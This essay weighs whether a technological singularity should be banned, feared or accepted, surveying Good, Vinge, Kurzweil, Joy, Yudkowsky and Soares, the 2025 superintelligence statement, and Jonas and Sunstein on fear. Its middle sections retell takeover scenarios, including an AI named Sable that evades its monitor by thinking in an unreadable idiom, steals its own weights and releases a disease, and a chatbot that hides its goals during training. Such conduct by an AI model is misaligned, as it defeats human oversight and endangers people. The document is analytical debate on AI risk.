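# Should a technological singularity be prohibited, feared or lived with?

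## What a technological singularity would be, and the responses to it

A technological singularity is a hypothetical period in which greater-than-human intelligence makes technological change so rapid and profound that people can no longer control or predict it. In most accounts this intelligence belongs to machines, though in some it belongs to people who have merged with machines. Proposed responses range from banning a singularity by law to welcoming it, and some critics doubt that the idea is coherent enough to need a response.

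This use of the word "singularity" comes from a conversation that the mathematician Stanislaw Ulam recalled in 1958. He and John von Neumann, a pioneer of computing, had discussed how accelerating technology seemed to be approaching "some essential singularity in the history of the race", after which human life could not continue in its familiar form. Three later writers developed the versions of the idea that people still debate.

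### Good, Vinge and Kurzweil

In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, the statistician I. J. Good (1965) supplied a mechanism for a singularity. He defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses even the cleverest person in every intellectual activity. Because designing machines is an intellectual activity, such a machine would design better machines than people can, its successors would do the same, and human intelligence would fall far behind. Good called this an "intelligence explosion", a term now used for a feedback loop in which AI systems design better AI systems, so that capability rises ever faster.

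Good concluded that the first such machine would be the last invention people need make, provided it is "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control". Writers often leave out that proviso. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *Intelligence Explosion FAQ* quotes the passage but stops just before it, even though the institute works on this problem of control.

Good was uncertain about the outcome. He opened the paper by claiming that human survival depends on building the machine early, and a few pages later he tried to estimate its value. An earlier estimate had put the economist J. M. Keynes's value to the world at £100,000 million or more. Good thought it might not be extravagant to value an ultraintelligent machine at a million times that, a "megakeynes", "although the sign is uncertain". The machine might let humanity survive indefinitely or make it redundant. He thought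 it more probable than not that someone would build one within the twentieth century, but no one did.

Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and science fiction writer, emphasized what people can know in advance. In *The Coming Technological Singularity*, Vinge (1993) listed four routes to superhuman intelligence: computers that "wake up", large networks that do so together with their users, interfaces so close that the user counts as superhuman, and biological improvement of the human brain. He said he would be surprised if superhuman intelligence came before 2005 or after 2030.

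Vinge argued by analogy that superhuman minds would bring a break in history. Animals solve new problems roughly as fast as natural selection works. Humans can run "what if" trials in their heads, and so solve many problems thousands of times faster. Minds that ran such trials much faster still would differ from us as we differ from animals, and at that point, he wrote, "our models must be discarded". He thought science-fiction writers had met this difficulty first, because they try to describe particular futures and kept running into "an opaque wall". He also distinguished his idea from von Neumann's, which seemed to concern ordinary progress. For Vinge, ordinary progress, however fast, yields only a glut of technical riches, and a singularity requires superhuman intelligence.

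In the opening chapter of his 2005 book *The Singularity Is Near* (*The Six Epochs* (2005), in The Kurzweil Library), the inventor Ray Kurzweil defined the singularity as a future period in which technological change is so rapid and its impact so deep that it transforms human life irreversibly. He bases the idea on what he calls the law of accelerating returns, the claim that evolution, and technology as its continuation, speeds up exponentially. He holds that the rate of progress doubles every decade, and calculates that, measured at the rate of the year 2000, the twentieth century achieved about 20 years' worth of progress and the twenty-first will achieve about 20,000 years' worth.

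The totals can be reconstructed by setting the rate of progress in 2000 at 1, doubling it every decade, and counting each decade at the rate it reaches by its end. The twentieth century then comes to 10 × (1 + ½ + ¼ + …), or about 20 years' worth of progress, and the twenty-first to 10 × (2 + 4 + … + 1,024), or 20,460 years' worth. These totals follow from the doubling, and they are only as good as the assumption that "the rate of progress" is a single, measurable thing.

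Kurzweil dates the singularity to 2045, when he expects machines to be redesigning themselves too quickly for unaided people to follow. He grants that exponential growth never becomes infinite, and describes the singularity as a rupture from the standpoint of people who have not enhanced themselves. He expects most people to be enhanced, because he thinks humans and machines will merge.

These three claims differ and partly conflict. Good's explosion needs a threshold, a machine good enough at designing machines, and could happen after decades of unremarkable progress, whereas Kurzweil's curve needs no threshold. Vinge says that forecasting fails at the singularity, but Kurzweil forecasts well into it, down to details such as nanorobots in the bloodstream. Kurzweil defends this by saying that physicists draw sound conclusions about the inside of black holes without having visited one. The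 comparison seems weak, because physicists have a tested theory of gravity to reason from and nobody has a comparable theory of civilisations.

*Correction: the last sentence above contains a slip and should read: "The comparison is weak: physicists have a tested theory of gravity to reason from, and nobody has a comparable theory of civilisations."*

### What the accounts share

The computer scientist Amnon Eden concluded in *The Singularity Controversy* (2016) that every careful account of a singularity combines acceleration, discontinuity and superintelligence. Acceleration is a rising rate of growth in some quantity, which is intelligence for Good, computation per dollar for Kurzweil and economic output for others. Discontinuity is a turning point past which people cannot foresee events, much as nobody outside a black hole can see past its horizon. Eden defines superintelligence as intelligence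 so far above ours that IQ tests no longer measure anything useful.

A person can accept some of these and reject the rest. According to Eden, the physicist Eric Chaisson accepts acceleration and superintelligence but sees no discontinuity, because on a cosmic scale the next step matters no more than earlier rises in complexity.

Eden also found that the word "singularity" covers two scenarios. In one, which he labels AI, machines surpass people. In the other, which he labels IA (intelligence amplification), people enhance themselves until they are superintelligent. He regards the AI scenario as among the greatest threats to human existence and the IA scenario as the opposite, and he blames much of the confusion in public debate on mixing them up. The distinction is useful, but it doesn't separate danger from benefit as neatly as he suggests. Good thought humanity needed an ultraintelligent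 machine to survive, and Kurzweil expects the nonbiological part of human intelligence to predominate from the 2030s, when an enhanced person would be mostly machine.

### Superintelligence, alignment and takeoff

In current debate, superintelligence usually means a system that greatly outperforms people at nearly all cognitive tasks. It could do so by speed alone. A system thinking a million times faster than a person would do about 114 years of human thinking in an hour. Vinge called this "weak superhumanity" and doubted that it was the interesting case, because a dog's mind running very fast for a thousand subjective years might never arrive at a human insight. "Strong superhumanity" would be a difference in the quality of thought, and he admitted that it is hard to say what that would be like.

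Alignment means that an AI system's goals and conduct are what people intend or would endorse. Older writing calls much the same thing "friendly AI". Eden reports that nearly all serious accounts locate the danger in indifference, much as people who build a motorway over an anthill bear the ants no malice. This worry has little to do with the robot uprisings of film. In the standard example, from the philosopher Nick Bostrom, well-meaning programmers give a superintelligence the top goal of making paperclips, and it converts the Earth into paperclip factories. A system could also aim at human welfare but misjudge what welfare is, and decide that everyone would be best off on hallucinogenic drugs.

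People disagree about morality, so it is unclear which values a machine should have. Eden notes that even if they agreed, software engineers can seldom guarantee that a program does what its specification requires.

Takeoff is the passage from roughly human-level AI to superintelligence. A fast takeoff would last hours or days, and a slow one years or decades. The speed matters because it determines how many mistakes people can make and still recover. In a fast takeoff, the builders of the first system may get only one attempt to align it. A slow takeoff leaves time for people to notice errors and pass laws, but also for rivals to catch up. The speed depends largely on how much each generation of AI shortens the work of building the next, and AI systems already do some of that work.

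### Will it happen, would it be good, and what should be done?

Whether a singularity will come, whether it would be good, and what to do about it are separate questions, but people often treat them as one, so a forecast of superintelligence sounds like an endorsement. Vinge, for example, thought the singularity would come if it was possible at all, and feared that its aftermath could be "pretty bad". He still proposed to steer it, because he believed that no law could stop it.

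John Danaher, an academic who writes on the philosophy of technology, offered a way to sort such positions in *The Singularity* (2012), a post on the blog Philosophical Disquisitions. He distinguished three theses and treated each as a point on a scale.

The explosion thesis holds that each AI will create a more intelligent one, up to some limit of intelligence or resources. Progressively more modest views hold that machines will exceed human intelligence without any runaway, that they will only match it, or that they will do neither. Danaher points out that machines somewhat above human level could raise most of the same practical problems, so doubting the explosion is not enough reason to dismiss the subject. He also thinks a 10% chance would be enough to warrant attention.

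The unfriendliness thesis is that any AI above human level is highly likely to have goals opposed to ours or to act against our goals. One argument for it is that the space of possible minds is vast and most of those minds would not share our values. Danaher points out that engineers do not pick minds from that space at random. He finds more support in Bostrom and Stuart Armstrong's orthogonality argument, according to which a high level of intelligence is compatible with nearly any final goal. The opposing view is that more intelligent beings have truer moral beliefs, and that holding true moral beliefs motivates them to act well.

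The inevitability thesis holds that people cannot avoid creating an unfriendly AI of this kind. Danaher divides the scale here into four:

- an unfriendly AI will come, and will have the power to realise its goals;
- it will come, but people can contain it;
- people can avoid it and build a friendly one, which he calls "AI-husbandry";
- people can avoid building either.

Someone who accepts all three theses, with the strong form of inevitability, should expect catastrophe. Someone who accepts both unfriendliness and husbandry can be cautiously optimistic. Those two theses are compatible if the unfriendliness thesis is about AI that people build without special care. Someone who expects AI to be friendly by default has reason to hurry. In 2012 Danaher was tentatively pessimistic. He put the chance of AI above human level at about 0.75 and thought it more likely than not that such AI would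 have antithetical goals. He was most pessimistic about avoiding the result, because people tend to build whatever is feasible and gives them an advantage.

Supporters of prohibition think superintelligence is possible and dangerous but not inevitable. Supporters of pacing, which means deliberately slowing the most advanced AI development without banning its goal, share the concern and hope that extra time will make husbandry work. Those who welcome the singularity accept the explosion, or at least the acceleration, but deny that the result must be hostile. Critics who reject the idea deny the explosion thesis, which removes most of the reason to discuss the other two theses. Advocates of coexistence, a lasting arrangement between people and more capable machines, think such machines may come but deny that one side has to replace the other. Danaher's scheme has no separate categories for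 pacing or coexistence, which concern how people act over time more than what they predict.

| Response | Will it happen? | Would it be good? | What should be done? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Prohibit | It could, unless governments prevent it | No, or not until stated conditions hold | Ban the development of superintelligence by law |
| Slow | Probably, and perhaps too soon | Only if safety work keeps up | Hold back the most advanced development for a time |
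| Welcome | Yes | Yes, on the whole | Build it, and guard against misuse |
| Reject the idea | No, or the question is confused | The promise misleads people | Attend to the AI that exists and to those who control it |
| Coexist | Probably | It can be, on the right terms | Work out how people and machines can live together |

Fear has no row because people use it both to argue for the first two responses and to criticize them. The rows overlap. A ban that lapses once developers meet its conditions resembles a long pause, and a person may want a pause to prepare for coexistence. Some who welcome the singularity hope for merger, in which people become more than human, and others would accept succession, in which machines replace humanity.

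## The case for prohibiting superintelligence

Proposals to ban superintelligence by law are recent, but the wish to stop machines before they overtake people is much older than computers. On 13 June 1863 The Press, a newspaper in Christchurch, New Zealand, printed *Darwin Among the Machines*, a letter by the future novelist Samuel Butler, signed "Cellarius". Butler applied the argument of Darwin's *On the Origin of Species*, published less than four years earlier, to machinery. He wrote that machines evolve, with their usefulness to people taking the place of natural selection. The watch, for instance, descends from the bulky clocks of the thirteenth century. He predicted that people would in time become to machines what horses and dogs are to people.

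Butler expected machines to treat people kindly, because they would need people to feed them, repair them and above all build new ones. But he saw people becoming more subservient to machines every day, and he ended by calling for "war to the death" against every machine. He wrote that anyone who called this impossible only proved that the servitude had begun. It is hard to tell how seriously he meant this. He later reworked the letter as a chapter of his dystopia *Erewhon* (1872), and Darwin took offence, according to Osborne's *In New Zealand, the young Samuel Butler suggests the Darwinian rise of machines over man*.

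### Joy's argument for relinquishment

Butler's machines could not reproduce without people, so they had a reason to keep people alive. Bill Joy, co-founder and chief scientist of the computer company Sun Microsystems, feared that this dependence was about to end. In his Wired essay *Why the future doesn't need us*, Joy (2000) traced his alarm to a 1998 conversation with Kurzweil. Kurzweil's forthcoming book quoted a passage by Theodore Kaczynski, the Unabomber, on how people might drift into such reliance on machines that turning them off would amount to suicide. Joy thought Kaczynski was murderous and criminally insane, but did not think this refuted his argument.

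Joy worried about genetic engineering, nanotechnology and robotics because each could produce things that copy themselves, whereas a bomb explodes only once. He had worked for 25 years on computer networks, where runaway copying is mostly a nuisance and at worst brings down a machine or a network. In the physical world it could do far more damage. In the scenario nanotechnologists call "gray goo", tiny machines multiply until they destroy the biosphere, perhaps after a simple laboratory accident. Joy also expected that by 2030 manufacturers could build computers a million times as powerful as the personal computers of 2000. He thought this might be enough for an intelligent robot, and that it would then be a small step to robots that make evolved copies of themselves.

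Joy expected the new technologies to put extreme power in the hands of individuals and small groups, a danger he called "knowledge-enabled mass destruction". Nuclear weapons had required rare materials and closely guarded information, and biological and chemical weapons had tended to require large-scale programmes. The new technologies would require only knowledge, which anyone can copy freely once it is out. Companies were also developing these technologies for profit, under competitive pressure, and had little to gain from publicizing the dangers.

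Joy did not think people could escape or defend themselves instead. Leaving the Earth would abandon most of its inhabitants, and the emigrants might well take the problem with them. The nanotechnologist Eric Drexler had proposed a kind of immune system for the biosphere, made of machines that would hunt down dangerous replicators. Joy objected that these machines could attack the biosphere itself, as in an autoimmune disease. He thought shields against robots and engineered organisms would arrive too late or be at least as dangerous as the threat. The only realistic alternative he saw was relinquishment, which meant limiting the development of technologies that are too dangerous by limiting the pursuit of certain kinds of knowledge.

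Joy's precedent was the United States' unilateral, unconditional decision to give up biological weapons, followed by the conventions against biological weapons (1972) and chemical weapons (1993). The United States reasoned that such weapons take enormous effort to create but little to duplicate, so a country that creates them may end up arming its enemies. That reasoning suits Joy's case. The precedent is weaker commercially, as he admitted, because germ weapons have no consumer market, while the research he wanted to limit also promised medicines and cheap energy. He expected verification to require inspection on an unprecedented scale, which would intrude on privacy and trade secrets. He also wanted engineers to adopt a code like the Hippocratic oath and to blow the whistle on violations.

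An early transhumanist reply, *Embrace, Don't Relinquish, the Future* (2000), dismissed relinquishment as unrealistic. Joy thought the breakthrough to nanotechnological assemblers was quite likely within 20 years, but nobody has built one. His point about knowledge has lasted better. In *ASI existential risk*, Nielsen (2025) argues that the fundamental danger of superintelligence lies in the power it would confer and in easier access to dangerous technologies, whether or not any machine escapes control. On this view, even a perfectly obedient superintelligence would be dangerous because of what people could order it to do. He thinks that much alignment research increases the danger by speeding up progress towards catastrophic capabilities.

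### Systems that nobody designed

The best-known current argument for a ban concerns machines that escape control. Eliezer Yudkowsky founded the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence in 2000 to build a superintelligence, but he soon came to fear the result. The organization is now the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), and Nate Soares is its president. MIRI (2024) called superintelligence "a global suicide bomb". In another MIRI document, its research leaders put the chance of human extinction at "upward of 90%" unless governments respond aggressively. Yudkowsky and Soares set out the case for general readers in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025). They limit the title's claim to superintelligence built with something like today's techniques and understanding of AI.

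Yudkowsky and Soares begin with how engineers make large language models. The engineers arrange billions of numbers in repetitive mathematical structures, and a fairly simple algorithm then adjusts the numbers over months while processing trillions of words. The final numbers determine how the model behaves, but nobody can read them as a programmer reads code. Yudkowsky and Soares describe such systems as "grown, not crafted". In *The Case for AI Doom Rests on Three Unsettled Questions*, Kraus (2025) recounts that they compare the engineers to parents, who know how to make a baby but have hardly any idea how its DNA will shape its behavior.

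The description is accurate, and the published replies concern what follows from it. Clara Collier, who herself worries about superintelligent AI, points out that engineers grow the most capable systems from text that people wrote, which carries human values and habits of thought. When these systems have misbehaved, their motives have not been very alien. A chatbot that flatters users into dependency does so because flattery increases engagement. Collier's *More Was Possible* (2025) also notes that Yudkowsky had reached the same conclusion by 2006, when he assumed that programmers would craft AI by hand. If both growing and crafting lead to doom, the argument can't depend much on the fact that engineers grow these systems.

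### Goals that nobody chose

Yudkowsky and Soares expect a superintelligence to have goals in the sense that the chess program Stockfish "wants" to win. Stockfish defends its queen because doing so reliably helps it win, and it need not feel anything. Training a system to succeed at long tasks therefore trains it to pursue ends. *Book Review*, in the newsletter Changing Lanes, reports some evidence that present models already take consequences into account. In one exercise, models judged work positively about 74% of the time, but only 3% of the time when they learned that positive judgments would bring "punishment", although the work was identical. The reviewer considers this a gesture towards a goal but not yet a goal.

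Yudkowsky and Soares argue, by analogy with evolution, that developers can't choose which goals a system acquires. Natural selection favoured people who left descendants, but it produced drives only loosely related to that goal, and people now use contraception and crave ice cream. In *Book Review*, the blogger Scott Alexander (2025) retells their parable of Mink, a chatbot whose makers train it to keep users engaged. The outcome worsens as Yudkowsky and Soares add complications. In the simplest version, Mink becomes superintelligent, cages people and makes them chat. If it turns out to prefer synthetic partners, it kills everyone and talks to those instead. Mink would have shown none of this during training, because saying the right things pleased its makers.

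*The problem* (2025), MIRI's introduction to the subject, applies the argument about the vast space of possible minds to goals, and adds that not knowing the details is no reason to treat good and bad outcomes as equally likely. Danaher's reply, that engineers do not pick at random, applies here too. Similarly, *Review of If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that if people train a system to do something, they should naturally expect it to come to prefer doing it.

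Kraus gives a better version of this reply. Evolution had no engineers who could stop the process, check the results, devise clever tests and change course, and who had to sell a useful product and comply with the law. He also thinks that near-future AI systems might help with alignment research while being safe enough to use. Yudkowsky and Soares answer that an AI able to solve alignment would already be too dangerous to trust, and that people could not tell a correct solution from a wrong one. Kraus finds this too bold, and it does seem to generalize from the research so far to all possible research.

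The two sides disagree most sharply over what an AI system's good behaviour shows. Collier notes that overt hostility like that of Microsoft's Bing chatbot in 2023 had become very rare by 2025, when ChatGPT had 700 million weekly users. Yudkowsky and Soares can reply that a system with other goals would behave well in training anyway, as Mink does. That is a fair warning that good conduct proves little. It also means that they count bad conduct in present systems as evidence for their view without counting good conduct against it, as Collier complains.

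### Whether a superintelligence would win

Yudkowsky and Soares think that if a superintelligence did have goals at odds with ours, people would fare like a cavalry regiment of 1825 against a modern army. The machine's chips would switch far faster than neurons fire, and it could copy itself in minutes and use science that nobody has yet discovered. As in the paperclip example, the danger is that the machine would be indifferent to people and might kill them as a side effect, for instance by boiling the oceans with waste heat from its industry.

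They illustrate this with a story about an AI named Sable. Its makers use a smaller AI to monitor it, but Sable learns to think in a language that the monitor does not understand. It steals a copy of its own weights (the numbers that determine its behaviour), runs that copy in secret and releases a disease that causes cancer. People desperate for cures give it more and more computing power, until it no longer needs them.

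Kraus replies that intelligence is not the same as power. People could have stopped Sable at each obstacle it overcomes. The company could have treated the unreadable idiom as a warning, guarded the weights better or set cheap AI monitors to read everything Sable wrote. Even a very clever machine might need long experimental work to invent microscopic self-copying factories. By then there might also be billions of other capable AI agents, some on our side. Yudkowsky and Soares expect those agents to collude with one another, since nobody would know how to steer them either, so their answer depends on alignment having failed for all of them.

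These are good reasons to doubt that defeat is certain, but most of them describe precautions that people could take, and Yudkowsky and Soares doubt that people will take them. Kraus thinks that job losses, scams and other disruptions on the way to superintelligence would alarm the public into action, but this political prediction is no easier to verify than Yudkowsky and Soares's.

### Only one attempt

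Yudkowsky and Soares argue that engineers cannot learn alignment from failures, as they usually do in other fields, because a failure with the first system able to kill everyone would leave nobody to learn from it. They also argue that tests on weaker systems cannot guarantee success, just as tests on Earth cannot guarantee that a spacecraft will survive near Mars. They compare alignment with building space probes, which engineers cannot easily repair after launch; running nuclear reactors, where a reaction can run out of control faster than operators can respond; and computer security, where an intelligent adversary looks for the one case the defenders missed.

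Collier thinks the whole argument depends on a fast takeoff, which the book introduces in two sentences and never defends. She observes that Yudkowsky once expected AI to pass almost instantly from the level of a village idiot to that of Einstein, but that it has spent a good while in between. Alexander similarly objects that Sable's sudden rise comes from an invented method of running one model on many chips at once, which he suspects the authors added to get the abrupt jump they needed. *AI 2027*, a scenario that he worked on, forecasts that several competing AIs will grow more dangerous over years, with chances to catch them.

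Yudkowsky has said that his argument does not depend on a fast takeoff, and he is partly right. Even on a smooth path, there must be a first system strong enough to win, and nobody can safely test what it does with that strength. But a smooth path makes earlier lessons more useful. If the first dangerous system closely resembles one that developers have studied for a year, they have relevant experience for the decisive attempt. Kraus finds no clear argument in the book for a sharp break between that system and earlier ones, and without one the premise supports serious worry but not a probability above 90%.

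If the risk of extinction is 95%, almost anything short of a ban looks reckless. Alexander puts the risk below 25% and works on more modest measures, such as making AI companies more transparent, although he grants that a treaty is the proportionate response if Yudkowsky and Soares are right. Kraus considers even a "small" chance of extinction arguably too high. In the discussion of *A reply to MacAskill on If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, the philosopher William MacAskill says that a person could consistently put the risk at 10% and believe that only a global moratorium would reduce it, but that he knows nobody who holds this view. He would rather try many measures at once, and he argues that how people govern an intelligence explosion matters much more than when it happens. At 10%, supporters of a ban have to show that it would work better than those other measures and that the benefits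 of delay outweigh the drawbacks.

### Conditional and permanent bans

A ban on superintelligence can be permanent, or it can be conditional and last only until certain requirements are met. Joy's relinquishment is closer to a permanent ban, since he held that some knowledge is best forgone and gave no test for when to pursue it again.

Despite their pessimism, Yudkowsky and Soares want a conditional ban. MIRI asks for delay "for as long as necessary". Under the treaty they propose, governments would monitor powerful computer chips, forbid research into more efficient training and, as a last resort, bomb the data centres of states that refused to comply. They expect this regime to last for decades rather than forever, and they hint that people might use the time to enhance human intelligence so that the enhanced people could work on alignment. MIRI also wants governments to build an "off-switch"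 now, so that they can halt development if the political will arises later.

In practice, the distinction depends on whether anyone could meet the conditions. If people can't tell a right solution to alignment from a wrong one, as Yudkowsky and Soares claim, then even decades of work will not produce a proof of safety that anyone should accept, and there will be no point at which their ban should end. Their solution is enhanced researchers, which makes the ban depend on a second speculative technology.

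### The October 2025 statement

The most widely supported call for a conditional ban is the one-sentence *Statement on Superintelligence*, launched on 22 October 2025 by the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on the risks of AI. Its signatories call for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until there is both broad scientific consensus that developers will build it safely and controllably, and strong public buy-in. Zvi Mowshowitz, a blogger on AI, included the condition in his headline, *New Statement Calls For Not Building Superintelligence For Now*.

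Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley who signed the call for a prohibition, said it "is not a ban or even a moratorium in the usual sense." He described it as a proposal to require adequate safety measures for a technology that its developers say has a significant chance of causing human extinction. His comments appear in the institute's announcement, *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition on Superintelligence* (Hardin, 2026).

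Russell has a point about the burden of proof. Drug companies must show that a medicine is safe before they sell it, and nobody calls that a ban on medicine. But a drug company applies to a named agency with published standards, while the signatories don't specify who would judge the scientific consensus or how much public support is enough. Russell's description of the statement also leaves out its second condition, public support, which goes beyond safety. A superintelligence that every scientist agreed was safe would remain illegal if the public did not want it.

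The signatories included Yoshua Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton, two pioneers of the methods behind current AI, and five Nobel laureates. Steve Bannon, once Donald Trump's chief strategist, and Susan Rice, Barack Obama's national security adviser, also signed. Others included a former chairman of the US Joint Chiefs of Staff, evangelical leaders, an AI adviser to the Pope, Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak and Prince Harry. The Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit research group, described them in its *AI Safety Newsletter #65* as the broadest group ever to sign an open letter on AI safety. The number of signatures passed 15,000 on the first day, by the Future of Life Institute's count, and later reached 71,390, including 5,000 from a parallel petition by the campaign group Ekō.

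Such different people could agree partly because the sentence they signed contains no reasons. A short preamble lists concerns from economic obsolescence to extinction, and a signatory needs to share only one. Bengio said systems must be incapable of harming people, while the evangelical leader Johnnie Moore called the creation of superintelligent machines immoral as well as dangerous. The actor Joseph Gordon-Levitt complained about companies that make "zillions of dollars serving ads".

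People who like AI can also support the statement without giving up much. Moore, Gordon-Levitt and the historian Yuval Noah Harari all said that they wanted AI tools for things like curing diseases, and that superintelligence was different. Whether developers can separate the two is a technical question that signatures cannot settle. The signatories might also disagree about when to lift the ban. Evidence that satisfied Bengio about safety would not address Moore's moral objection, and if the actor Stephen Fry is right that superintelligence is by definition a power that people could not control, nobody could ever meet the first condition for lifting it.

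### Consent, dignity, work and power

Several grounds for prohibition would remain even if the chance of extinction were small, and the simplest is lack of consent. Anthony Aguirre, executive director of the Future of Life Institute, complains that nobody developing these systems has asked humanity whether it agrees. A general rule that inventors need permission would be too broad, since it would also have covered electricity and the internet, which people did not vote on. Superintelligence differs in that its builders intend it to surpass everyone, and a person who objects cannot opt out of the consequences. However, the argument requires some way for humanity to give or refuse consent, and none exists at that scale.

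*The Pro-Human AI Declaration* (March 2026) sets out the other grounds at more length. It followed a January meeting in New Orleans, according to the Future of Life Institute. Its endorsers include the American Federation of Teachers, the actors' union SAG-AFTRA, the Congress of Christian Leaders and the Progressive Democrats of America. They object to a "race to replace" people as creators, carers and companions, and then in most jobs and decisions, with power passing to unaccountable institutions and their machines. They want the gains from AI shared broadly, no AI monopolies, and democratic support for major changes to work and civic life. Joy had found the same fear in Kaczynski's passage, in which a small elite keeps control of the machines and no longer needs anyone else's labour.

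Lost jobs and concentrated power are weaker grounds for this ban than for other policies. Systems well short of superintelligence could cause both, so a ban on superintelligence might prevent neither. Governments can also respond with taxes, competition law and public ownership. Job loss and concentrated power are stronger grounds for a ban if superintelligence would make them irreversible. People whose labour nobody needs have little bargaining power, and the endorsers specifically ask that AI development not limit humanity's agency over its future.

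The Declaration repeats the October statement's two conditions, except that it requires scientific consensus that developers *can* build superintelligence safely, rather than consensus that they *will*. The newer wording is easier to satisfy, since scientists might agree that a safe method exists but doubt that a company in a hurry would use it.

The endorsers' position on dignity goes further than either condition. They oppose legal personhood for AI systems and want developers to avoid designing systems that would deserve it. No safety research could meet that objection, and the Declaration sets no date for lifting it, so the Declaration amounts to a permanent ban on such systems.

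## Whether fear is a good guide

Supporters and opponents of a ban disagree about how likely a catastrophe is, and nobody has a reliable way to estimate the probability. Some people would decide without an estimate, by refusing to risk a terrible enough outcome at any odds. They recognise such outcomes partly by how much they fear them. The philosopher Hans Jonas defended this approach decades before anyone campaigned against superintelligence.

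### Jonas's heuristics of fear

In *The Imperative of Responsibility* (1979 in German, 1984 in English), Jonas argued that older ethics was no longer adequate for modern technology. Earlier moral rules mostly concerned people who lived at the same time and could see what they were doing to one another. Modern technology affects people who do not yet exist, and our power to act has grown faster than our ability to predict the consequences.

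Jonas's "heuristics of fear" is a method for finding out what people ought to protect. He thought that people recognise evils more readily than goods, much as a healthy person rarely thinks about health until illness threatens it. By imagining how humanity might perish or become degraded, people learn what they value in it. He derived two duties from this: to work out the distant effects of our actions, and to let the thought of those effects move us. The second duty takes effort because the victims would be strangers in the future. By fear he meant a deliberate concern for others, not panic.

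Jonas also gave a rule for decisions. Where everything is at stake, the "prophecy of doom" should count for more than the "prophecy of bliss". He had three reasons:

- Large ventures have many ways to fail and few ways to succeed. Evolution works in small steps and can absorb its mistakes, but technology takes large ones.
- Technological developments gather momentum, so people who are free to choose at the start may be unable to correct the course later.
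- Humanity's existence is an inheritance that no generation has the right to gamble with, whatever improvement it hopes for.

Jonas did allow some gambling for very high stakes. A statesman may risk a nation's existence to avert the worst evil, but not to win a greater good, because people can live without the greatest good but not with the greatest evil. Under this rule, the cures and abundance that superintelligence might bring would not justify a real risk of extinction, because people have so far lived without them. Jonas wanted to protect what humanity is as well as its survival, so the rule also counts against merging with machines if the result would no longer be recognisably human.

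### Sunstein's objection

The legal scholar Cass Sunstein made the best-known objection to this style of reasoning in *Laws of Fear* (2005). He criticized the strong form of the precautionary principle, which requires regulators to act against a possible danger even when the evidence is uncertain and the cost is high. He argued that it rules out every option, including inaction. A regulator who keeps a new medicine off the market prevents its side effects, but patients may die of the disease it would have treated. A country that gives up nuclear power may burn more coal.

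Sunstein thought people find the precautionary principle helpful only because they apply it selectively. They notice dangers that come easily to mind, largely ignore how unlikely a vivid disaster is, and care more about losing what they have than about missing a gain.

Fear of AI can also lead cautious people to support opposite policies. The Los Angeles Times' *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds* (2026) reports that President Trump has resisted a slowdown because he worries that China would gain an advantage. Someone who fears the technology itself would want that slowdown.

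A defender of Jonas can answer that his rule is narrower than the principle Sunstein attacked, because it applies only when humanity as a whole is at stake. If a pause delays a treatment, some patients die, which is a grave and irreversible loss, but the survivors can still develop the treatment. After extinction nobody can try again. The rule therefore condemns taking the risk but not pausing. Sunstein conceded much of this in the same book, where he endorsed an "Anti-Catastrophe Principle" for potentially catastrophic dangers whose probability nobody can estimate, provided that regulators also count the costs and new risks their precautions create.

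Jonas's rule against staking humanity's existence works against most arguments for haste, which are based on hopes of cures and growth. It fails if inaction could also end humanity. Suppose that only a superintelligence could prevent an engineered plague that would otherwise kill everyone. Building it and not building it would then both put everything at stake, so the rule could not settle the choice and we would have to compare probabilities. Anyone who argues this way has to show that the other danger really threatens everyone and that people with less capable machines could not deal with it.

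Jonas's rule has another weakness, separate from Sunstein's objection. If the mere possibility of doom is enough to reject a technology, anyone can block any technology by inventing a story about it. A usable version of the rule would have to require a mechanism for how the doom would happen, which other people could examine step by step. The argument that superintelligence would kill everyone meets that requirement, even if several of its steps are weak.

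### When fear fits its object

In *The Moralistic Fallacy* (2000), the philosophers Justin D'Arms and Daniel Jacobson distinguished whether an emotion fits its object from whether it is good to feel. Fear fits when its object is a real threat to something the person cares about and the fear is roughly in proportion to that threat. Whether fear is useful depends on what it leads people to do.

Whether a fear is justified is a separate question from whether it is useful. A climber on a narrow ledge has good reason to be afraid, but trembling makes a fall more likely. A child who believes that a monster lives in the pond is afraid of something that doesn't exist, but the fear may keep the child from drowning. Critics may show that alarm about a singularity leads to bad laws, and campaigners may show that it gets governments to act, but neither shows whether the danger is real.

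It is hard to judge how much fear is proportionate, because the loss would be so large and its probability is so uncertain. Fear is plainly reasonable at MacAskill's illustrative figure of 10%, since few people would board an aeroplane with a one-in-ten chance of crashing. The case for fear is much less clear at one in a million. The answer therefore depends on evidence about what AI systems can do and whether people can control them. That evidence includes the escapes from test environments and attacks on real companies that Mondaq lists among the events of summer 2026.

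### Frankenstein and the Apocalypse

The science-fiction writer Isaac Asimov thought people feared robots largely because they had heard too many stories in which a creation turns on its maker, as in Mary Shelley's *Frankenstein*. He called this fear the "Frankenstein complex". In the introduction to *The Rest of the Robots* (1964), he replied that people build safeguards into dangerous things, such as hilts on knives and banisters on stairs. His fictional engineers built Three Laws into every robot. The first forbids a robot to injure a human being or, through inaction, to allow one to come to harm.

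Asimov's stories are less reassuring than his introduction. In "Little Lost Robot" (1947), robots keep pulling researchers out of mild radiation that the researchers have chosen to risk, so the manufacturer secretly makes some robots without the clause about inaction. One of these hides among ordinary robots and moves to attack Susan Calvin, the robot psychologist who exposes it. A colleague had earlier accused her of having a Frankenstein complex, but her fear was justified because people had weakened a safeguard that got in the way of their work. Engineers today can train a language model to follow a rule, but they cannot make the rule a fixed part of its design, as Asimov's robot makers could.

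Asimov was right that a familiar story is not evidence, but a danger can still be real if someone has made a film about it. Ron Theusch, a Minnesota truck driver quoted on AI in the Los Angeles Times article, brought up the film *Terminator* and said that "people relate to that".

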